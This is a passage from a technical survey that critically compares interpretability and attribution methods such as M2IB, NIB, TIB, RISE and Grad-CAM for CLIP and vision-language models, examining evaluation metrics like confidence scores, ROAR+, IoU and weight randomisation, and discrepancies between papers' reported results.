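A method can also do well because it optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures. M2IB searches for a partly hidden input with a high cosine, which is close to what the confidence increase counts. RISE has an advantage on short texts for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues gave it 256 masks per caption, and there are only 256 ways to keep or hide eight tokens. Schulz and colleagues saw an extreme case when they checked how well each map predicted the effect of hiding random tiles. Occlusion, which hides one tile at a time and records the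 fall in the classifier's output, was perfect when few tiles were hidden, because its scores were the quantities being predicted. In the box test on the same network, however, it scored 0.296, compared with 0.620 for IBA.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A photo multiplied by a heatmap is mostly dark, with a few bright patches. CLIP's training data contained few images like this, so the image-text similarity may fall because the image is unusual rather than because an important region is missing.

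In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They set all the weights of an image classifier by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. The classifier counts the pixels of each colour on a fixed list and outputs the most common colour. One version ignores colours that aren't on the list. In the other, those colours activate extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network, which imitates how unpredictably a trained network behaves on unfamiliar images.

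One study ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the pixels the network used. It compared this ranking with the rankings from three tests that hide parts of the image, using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Unknown colours ignored | Unknown colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Hiding random sets of pixels (Sensitivity-n) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

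The insertion ranking was almost uncorrelated with the true ranking when the disturbance was present, and agreed with it only moderately when it was absent. The exact correlations are uncertain because the rankings cover few methods, and CLIP may perform better on masked photos than this artificial network does on unknown colours. But confidence drop and confidence increase rely on the same kind of altered image, so a slightly better score on them is weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

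### Removing and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker et al. introduced in 2019, removes the highlighted pixels from both the training and validation images, then trains a new network from scratch so that it is not tested on unfamiliar inputs. If this network is much less accurate than one trained on intact images, the map marked useful information.

Wang and colleagues adapted the test to CLIP and called it ROAR+:

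1. Make a map for every pair, and set aside 20% of the pairs for validation.
2. In the training photos, replace the pixels above the 75th percentile of the map with the mean of each colour channel. To test text maps, replace the top half of the tokens with padding instead.
3. Fine-tune CLIP on the altered pairs with its original contrastive loss, and do the same with a second copy on intact pairs.
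4. Measure both losses on the intact validation pairs.

The score is

ROAR+ = (l_c − l_o) / l_o

where l_c is the loss after training on altered (corrupted) pairs and l_o the loss after training on intact ones. If l_o is 2.0 and l_c is 2.2, the score is 10%, and higher is better.

The intact validation pairs are the main departure from ROAR. Wang and colleagues point out that in the original test each attribution method produces its own altered validation set, which makes the methods hard to compare. Using the same clean set for every method solves this, but it brings back the problem ROAR was designed to avoid, because the model now trains on photos with grey holes and is tested on photos without them. Its loss could rise because it missed information or because fine-tuning on damaged photos made it worse at normal ones.

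A scattered map might do more damage during fine-tuning than a compact one, even though it hides no object. If it marks a quarter of the pixels at random, every one of the 49 patches contains grey specks, whereas a compact map leaves most patches intact. Comparing each map with an equally scattered random one would separate the effect of scatter from the effect of hiding the object. Smoothness is known to matter in retraining tests, where blurring InputIBA's maps was enough to close its gap with Grad-CAM.

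ROAR+ also fine-tunes CLIP, which has already learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so removing dogs from a small training set doesn't remove its knowledge of dogs. Wang and colleagues used only 2,000 web pairs and 500 X-ray pairs, of which 400 and 100 were for validation.

Even a perfect retraining test would measure how much information about the caption a heatmap removes from the data, rather than the map's faithfulness to the original model, which may have used only part of that information. Suppose CLIP recognises "a photo of a dog" only by the sofa, because the two usually appear together. A faithful map marks the sofa. Once the sofas are removed, the retrained model can learn to use the dogs, so its loss barely rises and the faithful map scores low. A map that marks only the dogs also scores low, because the sofas remain. A map that marks both scores best, although the original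 model never used the dog.

The same applies when an image shows two dogs, because IBA tends to mark only one and the retrained model can still learn from the other.

Another problem with ROAR+ is the amount of computation it requires. Wang and colleagues compared six methods on the photos and texts of two datasets with five runs each, which meant fine-tuning 120 models, not counting those trained on intact pairs. Their search for M2IB's settings required another 324. The search chose the settings with the highest ROAR+ scores on pairs outside the test set, which gave M2IB some advantage on this measure.

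*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* omits ROAR+, citing the computation it requires, and omits insertion and deletion on the grounds that they need a classifier's confidence. The second reason is weaker, because cosine similarity could replace that confidence, as it does in the confidence drop metric.

### Overlap with human boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the area M that the map highlights with the area B inside a human-drawn box:

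IoU = area(M ∩ B) / area(M ∪ B)

Heatmap scores are continuous, so deciding which pixels count as highlighted requires a cut-off. Wang and colleagues use a "threshold (75%)", which could mean the top quarter of the pixels or all pixels above 75% of the maximum score. The first reading is more likely, because elsewhere they call the ROAR+ cut-off a "75% threshold" and also describe it as a percentile. Their released code would show which one they used.

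If the map always marks a quarter of the image, its size limits the score. When the map covers a share m of the image and the box covers a share b, the IoU can't exceed the smaller share divided by the larger one. For m = 25%, the table lists this maximum and the approximate score of a map that marks pixels at random.

| Box covers | Highest possible IoU | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
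| 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Even the best map the test allows for a small lung lesion can therefore score only 0.2. Wang and colleagues give two other reasons for M2IB's low average of 22.59% on chest X-rays. First, M2IB's maps follow the shape of a region, while the labels are rectangles. If an object fills 60% of its box, for example, a map that matches its outline exactly has an IoU of 0.6. Second, the model M2IB was explaining had no training in detection.

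The box test of Schulz and colleagues has no such ceiling, because it marks exactly as many pixels as the box contains. If a share r of the marked pixels falls inside the box, the IoU is r/(2 − r), so a share of 0.62 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.45. Schulz and colleagues rejected using the share of the map's total score that falls inside the box, because a few extreme pixels can dominate the sum. On ResNet-50, that measure would have ranked plain gradients first, although they scored close to random in the degradation test.

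The larger problem is that the overlap depends on the model as well as the map, whichever formula is used. Wang and colleagues found that M2IB's maps were more accurate for a CLIP model fine-tuned on chest X-rays than for the original. The attribution method was the same, so the improvement came from the model. Someone could also score well without any model by always highlighting the part of the lungs where disease is most common. IoU can still be useful for comparing methods on one model, but only to the extent that the model relies on the regions inside the boxes.

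### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo et al. (2018) proposed a test that replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and checks whether the map changes. If a map of "a dog" looks the same after all the weights are randomized, it can't be explaining what the model learned. The test needs neither boxes nor altered images.

Schulz and colleagues randomised a network's weights and measured how much the heatmaps changed using SSIM, which scores how similar two images look, with 1 meaning identical. Randomising only the last layer lowered IBA's SSIM by about 0.4 and that of integrated gradients by more than 0.4. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar even when much of the network was random. Yet GuidedGrad-CAM, which relies partly on guided backpropagation, had the highest score in one of their degradation tests, which hide parts of the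 image. A method can therefore do well on a degradation test even if part of it barely depends on the trained weights.

The randomisation test checks whether a heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomised, but passing it is weak evidence that the heatmap is correct. An inverted map, which marks everything except the regions the model used, changes just as much as the correct one. Raw attention in CLIP's image encoder also passes once the attention layers are randomised, even though its map does not depend on the caption.

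The results for M2IB are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues show example maps that change as the weights are randomised, and conclude that M2IB passes. They also report that the change appears larger when the randomisation reaches layer 9 and the layers before it, which they explain by the bottleneck being at layer 9. But randomising just the later layers leaves the features at the bottleneck unchanged and affects the map only through the mask. If the map changes little at that stage, it may mostly reflect the size of the features, as it would with a nearly uniform mask. Measuring the change at each layer, as Schulz and colleagues did, would show how serious this problem is.

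### Models with a known answer

The most direct test of faithfulness uses a model whose relevant features are known. Designing the data around certain features doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge, so a faithful heatmap would have failed a test based on the intended features.

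This is why AttributionLab's weights are set by hand. The main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and every pixel of a listed colour affects the output equally. Pixels of the target colour count in favour of the answer, and pixels of the other listed colours count against it. If aⱼ is a pixel's score in the map and gⱼ its true contribution, then

precision = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ|

recall = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |gⱼ|

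Precision is the share of the map that lies on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant area that the map covers. Zhang and colleagues combine them into an F₁ score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and count 0.5 as a pass.

IBA and Grad-CAM both passed the test for evidence in favour of the answer. Both had high recall, but IBA was more precise, partly because enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse map blurs it. Neither method can show evidence against the answer, so the test left that out. The test also scored their heatmaps against a blurred version of the correct heatmap, so their scores are hard to compare with those of pixel-level methods.

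Integrated gradients passed when the baseline matched the images' dark grey background, which had a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. It failed with a black baseline, the usual default, probably because the grey background could then receive scores. Real photos have no true background colour to use as a baseline, so this result is a serious warning for anyone who uses a black one.

DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test scored positive or negative evidence separately. LIME's result depended on how another program divided the image into regions.

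The evidence for IBA is encouraging but limited. Some AttributionLab researchers had also worked on variants of IBA, though the test is easy to check. A pass mark of 0.5 is lenient, because a map that marks every pixel would reach it whenever the relevant pixels cover at least a third of the image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Counting colours is also much simpler than recognising a dog, and their networks have no self-attention. The results therefore don't cover long background tokens or a summary token that has already combined information from the patches, both of which could mislead M2IB on CLIP.

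The closest recent test for vision-language models is by Huang and colleagues, who measured the IoU of TIB and eight earlier methods on original and altered captions. The overlap fell for every method when the caption contained a wrong detail. But they planted the errors in the captions, so the test shows what is wrong with the text, not which regions CLIP relied on. They also count higher overlap as better for the altered captions, whereas Bilgiç and colleagues count overlap with the visible object as a fault when the text names something absent. Which is right depends on the altered detail. If the caption gets only a dog's colour wrong, the map should probably still mark the dog, but if "dog" has become "cat", a high overlap may be a forced explanation.

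A planted feature would avoid this ambiguity. Researchers could fine-tune CLIP on photos in which a small coloured square determines the caption, then move or remove the square to confirm that the similarity score depends on it. This check is essential because the network Zhang and colleagues trained did not use half of its intended features. If the score does depend on the square, a map that missed the square would be wrong, however plausible it looked.

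## What the head-to-head comparisons found

The papers that introduced M2IB, NIB and TIB each compare the new method with earlier ones on CLIP, and each ranks its own method first overall. All three comparisons used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and included image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, so we can check their scores against each other. Some scores agree almost exactly, but others differ by a factor of four or five.

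### M2IB and five competitors

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 captioned web images and 500 chest X-rays with descriptions. For the X-rays they used CXR-RePaiR, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology data. Kernel SHAP, one of the methods they compared it with, hides random parts of the input and estimates Shapley values from the effects. The scores below are averages over ten runs (five for ROAR+), and higher is better.

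| Test | Grad-CAM | Saliency | Kernel SHAP | RISE | Chefer's method | M2IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images, confidence increase | 17.84 | 22.95 | 25.18 | 35.72 | 37.41 | 41.55 |
| Web images, ROAR+ | 2.29 | 6.88 | 1.56 | 3.15 | 7.66 | 10.59 |
| X-ray images, confidence increase | 12.64 | 35.08 | 10.24 | 7.28 | 21.44 | 45.92 |
| X-ray images, ROAR+ | 3.54 | 25.46 | 12.67 | 16.79 | 24.42 | 38.70 |
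| X-ray images, IoU | 5.56 | 21.60 | 7.77 | 10.97 | 21.65 | 22.59 |
| Web captions, confidence increase | 29.71 | 38.96 | 46.87 | 38.31 | 38.42 | 38.55 |
| Web captions, ROAR+ | 43.23 | 43.74 | 47.46 | 49.04 | 53.57 | 60.41 |
| X-ray descriptions, confidence increase | 36.24 | 18.88 | 34.12 | 57.20 | 28.08 | 35.48 |
| X-ray descriptions, ROAR+ | 11.07 | 15.79 | 14.28 | 12.09 | 9.11 | 16.31 |

M2IB scored best on every image test, but on IoU it led Chefer's method and saliency by only about one point. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP may have done no better than chance on IoU, since a random map would score about 8% if the boxes covered a tenth of the image.

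Wang and colleagues chose M2IB's settings by their ROAR+ scores on separate image-text pairs. This tuning probably matters more for web images than for X-rays, and M2IB's lead on web images might depend on it. The median of the 27 combinations tried on web images scored 8.25, not far above the 7.66 that Chefer's method reached in the main test. These figures are only roughly comparable because the search used 500 pairs and the main test 2,000. With the same settings, M2IB scored 18.16 on web captions in the search and 60.41 in the main test. M2IB's lead on X-rays doesn't depend on careful tuning, since even the worst combination scored 25.20, about level with saliency, the best competitor.

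M2IB's results are weaker on text. Kernel SHAP had the highest confidence increase on web captions, and RISE had by far the highest on X-ray descriptions, where its confidence drop was also about half of M2IB's (1.16 against 2.28). ROAR+, the measure used to tune M2IB, was the only one on which it led both text tests, and its ROAR+ lead over saliency on X-ray descriptions was smaller than the standard errors.

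RISE took 7.8 seconds for one image-caption pair, and M2IB took 1.2. But 2,048 of RISE's 2,304 forward passes were for the image. If every pass took equally long, the 256 text passes would take about 0.9 seconds. RISE may be no slower than M2IB for someone who wants only a map of a short caption.

The randomisation test of M2IB doesn't help rank the methods, because Wang and colleagues judged its maps by eye and did not show the same test for the other methods.

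### How much better is NIB?

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* compares methods on Conceptual Captions, ImageNet and Flickr8k, a set of photos with human-written descriptions. The percentages are multiples of 0.05 for Conceptual Captions and 0.1 for the other two, which suggests samples of 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and 1,000 from each of the others.

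Zhu and colleagues ran M2IB with β = 0.1 in the main comparison, and a table in their appendix gives its scores for other values, including β = 0.01. Lower drop scores and higher increase scores are better.

| Test | Grad-CAM | RISE | Chefer's method | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, image drop | 4.11 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
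| Conceptual Captions, image increase | 20.20 | 28.80 | 33.65 | 39.30 | 38.65 | 42.50 |
| Conceptual Captions, text drop | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Conceptual Captions, text increase | 34.40 | 43.95 | 45.30 | 37.40 | 44.00 | 43.95 |
| ImageNet, image drop | 2.55 | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, image increase | 33.9 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| ImageNet, text drop | 2.64 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 2.60 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
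| ImageNet, text increase | 25.7 | 46.8 | 29.9 | 25.4 | 41.7 | 56.1 |
| Flickr8k, image drop | 5.19 | 3.01 | 2.62 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Flickr8k, image increase | 13.6 | 5.7 | 26.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| Flickr8k, text drop | 2.18 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Flickr8k, text increase | 34.2 | 46.4 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 47.6 | 55.3 |

Zhu and colleagues claim average improvements over state-of-the-art methods of 9% for images and 58.83% for text. Both figures match the average of NIB's relative gains over M2IB alone in their results, with M2IB's β set to 0.1. With β set to 0.01, the same calculation puts NIB about 3% behind M2IB on images and about 40% ahead on text. NIB's advantage on images therefore depends on a poor choice of β for M2IB, at least on these scores.

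Choosing β after seeing the test scores favours M2IB, but Zhu and colleagues also tried different layers and step counts for NIB on the same three datasets.

NIB doesn't score best on every measure, even in the original comparison. RISE had a slightly higher image increase on ImageNet, and Chefer's method had a slightly higher text increase on Conceptual Captions. Both gaps could be due to chance, because percentages like these have a standard error of more than one point with 1,000 or 2,000 pairs. RISE may also have been at a disadvantage, because Zhu and colleagues list 301 forward passes for it, far fewer than in the 2023 comparison.

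NIB was 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast as M2IB, depending on the dataset. The paper's figure of 63.95% is the average reduction in time per pair. NIB processed 1.58 to 2.45 pairs per second, against 0.66 to 0.80 for M2IB and about 0.1 for RISE. Chefer's method was faster than NIB on ImageNet (2.79 against 2.45 pairs per second) and Flickr8k (2.46 against 2.20).

The measured speeds are more useful than the paper's count of passes through the network, because the count lists no backward passes for saliency or Chefer's method, although both need them to compute gradients.

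### TIB and the overlap with outlined objects

Huang and colleagues compared nine methods on RefCOCO, a set of photos paired with phrases that refer to particular objects, whose outlines are known. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) introduced one of the competing methods, FIxLIP. It hides many combinations of image patches and text tokens, then fits a score to each part and each pair of parts so that the scores together reproduce CLIP's similarity as closely as possible. Because it scores pairs, FIxLIP can show that a patch showing a dog matters because of the word "dog", which an ordinary heatmap cannot.

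The table gives IoU for the original captions, with standard deviations over five runs, and for captions with one altered detail.

| Method | Original captions | One detail altered |
|---|---|---|
| TIB | 16.26 ± 1.02 | 11.83 |
| M2IB | 14.20 ± 2.18 | 8.73 |
| FIxLIP | 13.82 ± 2.27 | 8.55 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 13.48 ± 2.43 | 8.26 |
| Chefer's method | 12.83 ± 2.68 | 7.81 |
| NIB | 11.96 ± 2.05 | 7.08 |
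| FastIG | 11.92 ± 2.86 | 7.12 |
| RISE | 10.65 ± 3.12 | 6.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.89 ± 3.34 | 5.36 |

TIB leads M2IB by about 2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.1 if the runs were independent, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The order of M2IB, FIxLIP, Grad-ECLIP and Chefer's method could easily be due to chance.

Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, yet its scores varied more between runs than those of any other method. Something other than the maps must have changed, perhaps the choice of pairs. But if each run averaged thousands of pairs, a different sample would be unlikely to move the result by 3 points. If every method saw the same pairs in each run, comparing the methods within each run would rank them more reliably than these averages do.

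FIxLIP also takes a lot of compute, and its accuracy depends on how many combinations it evaluates. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) tests a more efficient way to calculate FIxLIP's scores, using 1,000 to 100,000 calls to CLIP. The original FIxLIP experiments used even more calls, while M2IB needs about 100 forward passes.

Huang and colleagues also compared four methods on the confidence scores, using 5,000 image-caption pairs each from Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k. On photos from Conceptual Captions, TIB's confidence drop was almost the same as NIB's (1.00 against 1.03), and its confidence increase was higher (41.21% against 38.80%). On the captions, M2IB had the lowest drop of the four.

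When Huang and colleagues left out the 20% of pairs for which TIB predicted the highest variance, IoU rose from 16.26 to 18.11 for TIB, from 14.20 to 15.05 for M2IB and from 8.89 to 10.32 for Grad-CAM. One could therefore use TIB's variance to decide which pairs to trust and make the maps with another method.

### The same methods in different papers

The next table compares the confidence drops reported on Conceptual Captions in the three papers. The unit is 0.01 in cosine similarity, so a drop of 1.11 means the similarity fell by about 0.011 on average.

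| Method | Images, 2023 | Images, 2025 | Images, 2026 | Text, 2023 | Text, 2025 | Text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.96 | 4.11 | 8.07 | 2.19 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Saliency | 1.99 | 10.44 | – | 1.78 | 1.07 | – |
| RISE | 1.12 | 1.42 | – | 1.30 | 0.80 | – |
| Chefer's method | 1.63 | 2.01 | – | 1.06 | 0.93 | – |
| M2IB | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| NIB | – | 0.94 | 1.03 | – | 0.27 | 1.13 |
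| TIB | – | – | 1.00 | – | – | 1.10 |

M2IB's image drop hardly changes between papers. The CA-M2IB study also reran M2IB and got an IoU of 23.04 on X-rays, close to the original 22.59. M2IB's image scores are therefore reproducible, though what they measure is debatable.

Saliency's image drop, by contrast, is 1.99 in one paper and 10.44 in another. The most likely cause is how the researchers scaled the maps before multiplying the photo by them. A pixel-level map often has a few extreme values. If the highest value is 100 and a typical pixel has 2, dividing by the maximum leaves the typical pixel at 2% of its brightness, and the photo turns almost black. Capping all values at 10 first would leave the typical pixel at 20%.

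Two other results support this explanation. FastIG and MFABA, which also score individual pixels, had image drops of 10.51 and 10.19 in the 2025 comparison, close to saliency's 10.44. On captions, where the test keeps or removes whole tokens and scaling can't matter, saliency did better in 2025 than in 2023. Saliency's image drop is therefore probably weak evidence of whether it found the right pixels.

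Grad-CAM's image drop was twice as high in the 2026 paper as in the 2025 paper, while M2IB's was the same in both. Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer in many ways, so the two papers may well have tested different versions. In the 2026 paper, Grad-CAM had a higher confidence increase than M2IB on RefCOCO photos (46.38% against 45.52%), despite having the lowest IoU of all nine methods.

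The most important contradiction is in the text results. NIB had a lower text drop than M2IB in 2025 (0.27 versus 1.71) but a higher one in 2026 (1.13 versus 0.90). Each method seems to have a separate problem.

M2IB probably had unsuitable settings in the 2025 paper. The other four methods in both of the first two papers had lower text drops in 2025 than in 2023, so the test had become easier, if anything, yet M2IB got worse. With β between 0.01 and 0.03, its drop would have been 0.93 to 0.98, close to its results in the other two papers. Wang and colleagues also chose β = 0.1 for web captions, but the same β can have different effects in different code.

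NIB's decline in 2026 is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues describe a cut-off at the top quarter of the tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the top half. This difference seems unlikely to explain the decline, because Grad-CAM's text scores are almost identical in 2025 and 2026 and would probably have changed if the test had become much stricter.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. NIB's text drop depends strongly on the layer, and in the 2025 paper layers 2 and 6 gave drops of 1.17 and 0.99, with increases of about 40%. Huang and colleagues report a similar drop of 1.13 and an increase of 40.5% for NIB, although they say they used the ninth layer. Counting layers from 1 instead of 0 wouldn't explain the mismatch, because NIB's drop at layer 8 was only 0.37. Checking both papers' code could settle the matter, but until someone does, NIB's large advantage on text is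 unconfirmed.

### Better confidence scores but less overlap

On photos, NIB also beats M2IB on confidence drop and confidence increase in the 2026 comparison, but its IoU on RefCOCO is lower (11.96 against M2IB's 14.20). Both results can be right because the two kinds of test use the map differently.

Huang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then mark everything above 0.5. Suppose an object covers 12 of the 49 patches, and a map gives two of these patches a score of 1, the other ten 0.45 and the background 0. The cut-off marks only the two brightest patches, so the IoU is 2/12, or about 17%. Marking the top quarter of the image instead, as Wang and colleagues apparently did, would select all 12 patches and give an IoU of 100%. A method whose maps have a few bright peaks can therefore get a low IoU even if it ranks the patches correctly. NIB's maps may be like this, and comparing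 its IoU under both cut-offs would test it.

Huang and colleagues say they followed M2IB's setup for their M2IB baseline, but they give a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 1. Starting from M2IB's usual λ of 0.9933, ten steps at that rate would lower λ only to about 0.9926. The mask would stay open, and the map would mostly show which patches have large features. M2IB's unchanged image drop suggests that they ran it at its original rate. If they had used 0.01, a map from a barely changed mask would have scored as well as a properly optimised one, which would be a serious problem for the test.

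The retraining-style tests also gave mixed results. On web images, M2IB came last of the four methods on one version of the score (48.96, against 57.01 for Grad-CAM) and second on another (68.20, against 57.33 for Grad-CAM).

### Tests by researchers without a bottleneck method

Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own method, Grad-ECLIP, which does not use a bottleneck. They ran insertion and deletion tests with ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set. Each test changed 0.5% of the image per step for 100 steps, and they measured CLIP's classification accuracy at each step.

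Grad-ECLIP had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores of all the methods compared, including M2IB, Chefer's method and Grad-CAM. A paired test against the runner-up gave p < 0.001. CLIP Surgery did about as well on insertion but poorly on deletion, because its maps score the whole object almost equally high and don't single out the most important pixels. Grad-ECLIP also led on most scores in a similar test that matched photos and captions from MS COCO.

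This test measures how often CLIP still picks the right class out of 1,000, and unlike the confidence scores, it isn't distorted by the scaling of the maps. It also partly answers the objection that Grad-ECLIP's single-head maps explain an altered model. That altered model could hardly classify photos, so the accuracy in this test presumably came from the original CLIP.

The result is the best evidence against M2IB on images, but it isn't decisive. M2IB's published settings came from a search on ViT-B/32, and new settings for ViT-B/16 might have improved its scores. Zhao and colleagues also left RISE and the Shapley methods out of the scored comparison because they take so much computation.

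*Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, is a smaller study of nine methods, none of them Calixto's own. It tests how much each method's maps change when the photo changes slightly. Calixto used ViT-B/16 and 5,285 photos, and altered each pixel by a small amount in the direction that raised the photo's similarity to the caption. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after the alteration.

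| Method | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.655 | 0.615 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.636 | 0.588 |
| M2IB | 0.605 | 0.538 |
| RISE | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

M2IB was among the three most stable methods by this measure. Part of its instability may come from its own noise, and running it twice on each unaltered photo would measure how much. RISE's correlation was near zero even for the smallest change, which suggests that its maps were mostly noise, probably because it used too few masks.

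Stability is also a poor measure of faithfulness. When Calixto compared the maps by SSIM, raw attention was the most stable method, scoring 0.877 for the smallest alteration, and Grad-ECLIP was less stable than M2IB. Raw attention is stable partly because it doesn't depend on the caption. Since the alterations were designed to raise the similarity, a faithful map might have had to change.

### Chest X-rays and other medical images

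M2IB's lead over other methods looks strongest in medicine, at least on the confidence scores and ROAR+ for images. The IoU of 22.59% is less encouraging for a doctor who wants to find a lesion. If the box covers 10% of the X-ray and the map marks 25% of the X-ray, this IoU means the map covers about 64% of the box, but roughly three quarters of the marked area lies outside it. Wang and colleagues suggest that M2IB could eventually be used to detect and outline findings without training for the task. At this level of accuracy, its maps could at most provide a rough starting point for a separate segmentation method.

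The model may matter as much as the attribution method. In one X-ray shown by Zhao and colleagues, the original CLIP matched the word "lobe" to the whole lung lobe, while a fine-tuned version located the abnormality. Wang and colleagues also found that M2IB's maps become more accurate after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues show only example maps for MRI and CT scans. They couldn't score these maps because the scans came from a dataset without outlines of the relevant regions.

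### Which encoders the tests cover

Apart from the radiology model's scores, all the scores for NIB and TIB and nearly all those for M2IB come from two image encoders that OpenAI released in 2021, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues tried larger models, but only to study TIB's predicted variance. Zhao and colleagues show example Grad-ECLIP maps for a convolutional version of CLIP and for BLIP, another image-text model, but give no scores for them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, from 2026, still uses the same two sizes of vision transformer.

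FIxLIP's developers applied it to both CLIP and the newer SigLIP, and Bilgiç and colleagues found that Chefer's method hardly responded to the text on SigLIP. But none of the comparisons above includes scores for a bottleneck method on SigLIP or its successor, SigLIP 2, which was trained with the aim of improving localisation.

M2IB's and NIB's results depend on which layer is used, and M2IB's also depend on β and the noise variance. A larger encoder may have 24 layers instead of 12, so layer 9 would no longer be near the end of the network. The published settings and rankings may therefore not carry over to such an encoder.

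## Models that generate text

A model that writes about an image generates its text one token at a time, so there is a probability to explain for each token rather than a single similarity score. Each token could therefore have its own attribution map. Earlier tokens also affect these probabilities, sometimes so strongly that the image hardly matters.

### How the image enters a language model

In the most common design, a vision encoder (often CLIP's) turns the photo into patch tokens, and a small network called a projector converts them into vectors that a language model can process alongside words. *Instruction-Guided Cross-Modal Clustering for Training-Free Visual Token Pruning in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type, uses 576 image tokens for a 336 × 336 photo. Its high-resolution successor, LLaVA-NeXT, can use up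 to 2,880. A map with 576 cells is a 24 × 24 grid, much finer than the 7 × 7 grid of CLIP's ViT-B/32.

CLIP's similarity score never uses the final patch tokens, but here the patch tokens are the only route from the photo to the answer. For a photo I and a question q, the probability of an answer with n tokens is

p(y | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | I, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Inside the language model, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The image tokens usually come first, so the question and the answer can draw on them, but not the other way around.

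### A bottleneck on the image tokens

M2IB doesn't fit this design because the method of Wang and colleagues needs an image vector and a text vector in a shared space. IBA's original loss fits better. Predicting the next token is a classification task with the whole vocabulary as the classes, so the token's log-probability can serve as the fit term:

1. Let the model write its answer, choose one token yₜ to explain, and hold the question and the earlier words fixed.
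2. Mix the image tokens at one layer with noise, as IBA does, and leave the text tokens alone.
3. Fit the mask to minimise L = −ln p(yₜ | Z, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + β × D, where Z is the noisy image tokens and D is the information they transmit.
4. Add up the information in each image token and arrange the sums in a grid.

Jiang and colleagues applied IBA to BERT in much the same way, but their target was a class label and their map showed scores for words.

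The choice of layer matters even more here than in a classifier. Noise added at the input of the language model affects everything that follows. If it is added ten layers later, the vectors for the question and the earlier words already contain information from the photo, which the noise doesn't remove. An empty map would then show only that the remaining layers didn't need the image tokens again.

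The method would also be slow. IBA runs 10 steps with 10 noisy copies each, so every token would take 100 forward and backward passes through the language model, and a 20-token caption would take 2,000.

No published paper appears to test bottleneck masks on the image tokens of a generative model with the next token's log-probability as the target. Two arXiv searches found bottleneck masks for text classifiers and for CLIP but none for this setup, though a paper may exist elsewhere.

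*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) comes close to information-bottleneck attribution. It fits a heatmap to an open-ended answer so that removing the highlighted pixels should lower the model's score for that answer, and restoring them to a blurred photo should raise it. It works on pixels and doesn't add noise to tokens, so its scores don't measure amounts of information.

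### "Banana", then "yellow"

Suppose a model has written "The banana is" and the next word is "yellow". The table gives invented probabilities for "yellow" and, with a photo of an unripe banana, for "green". The total loss is −ln p, where p is the word's probability, plus the information penalty.

| What the mask keeps | Penalty | p("yellow") | Total loss | p("green") | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
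| The whole photo | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| The banana | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

For "yellow", the best mask is empty, which is correct because the words "The banana is" are enough to predict "yellow" without the photo. For "green", the best mask keeps the banana, because the model would predict the wrong colour from the words alone.

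The fit term measures only the information the photo adds to the earlier words. If nine in ten sentences beginning "The banana is" continued with "yellow" and the rest with "green", the uncertainty about the next word would be 0.47 bits, and photos could supply at most that much information about it on average.

An empty map can also mean that β is too high. The two cases can be distinguished by checking p: a value of 0.90 shows that the words were sufficient, while 0.05 shows that the fit failed. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 would hide the fact that it is empty, as it does for mismatched captions.

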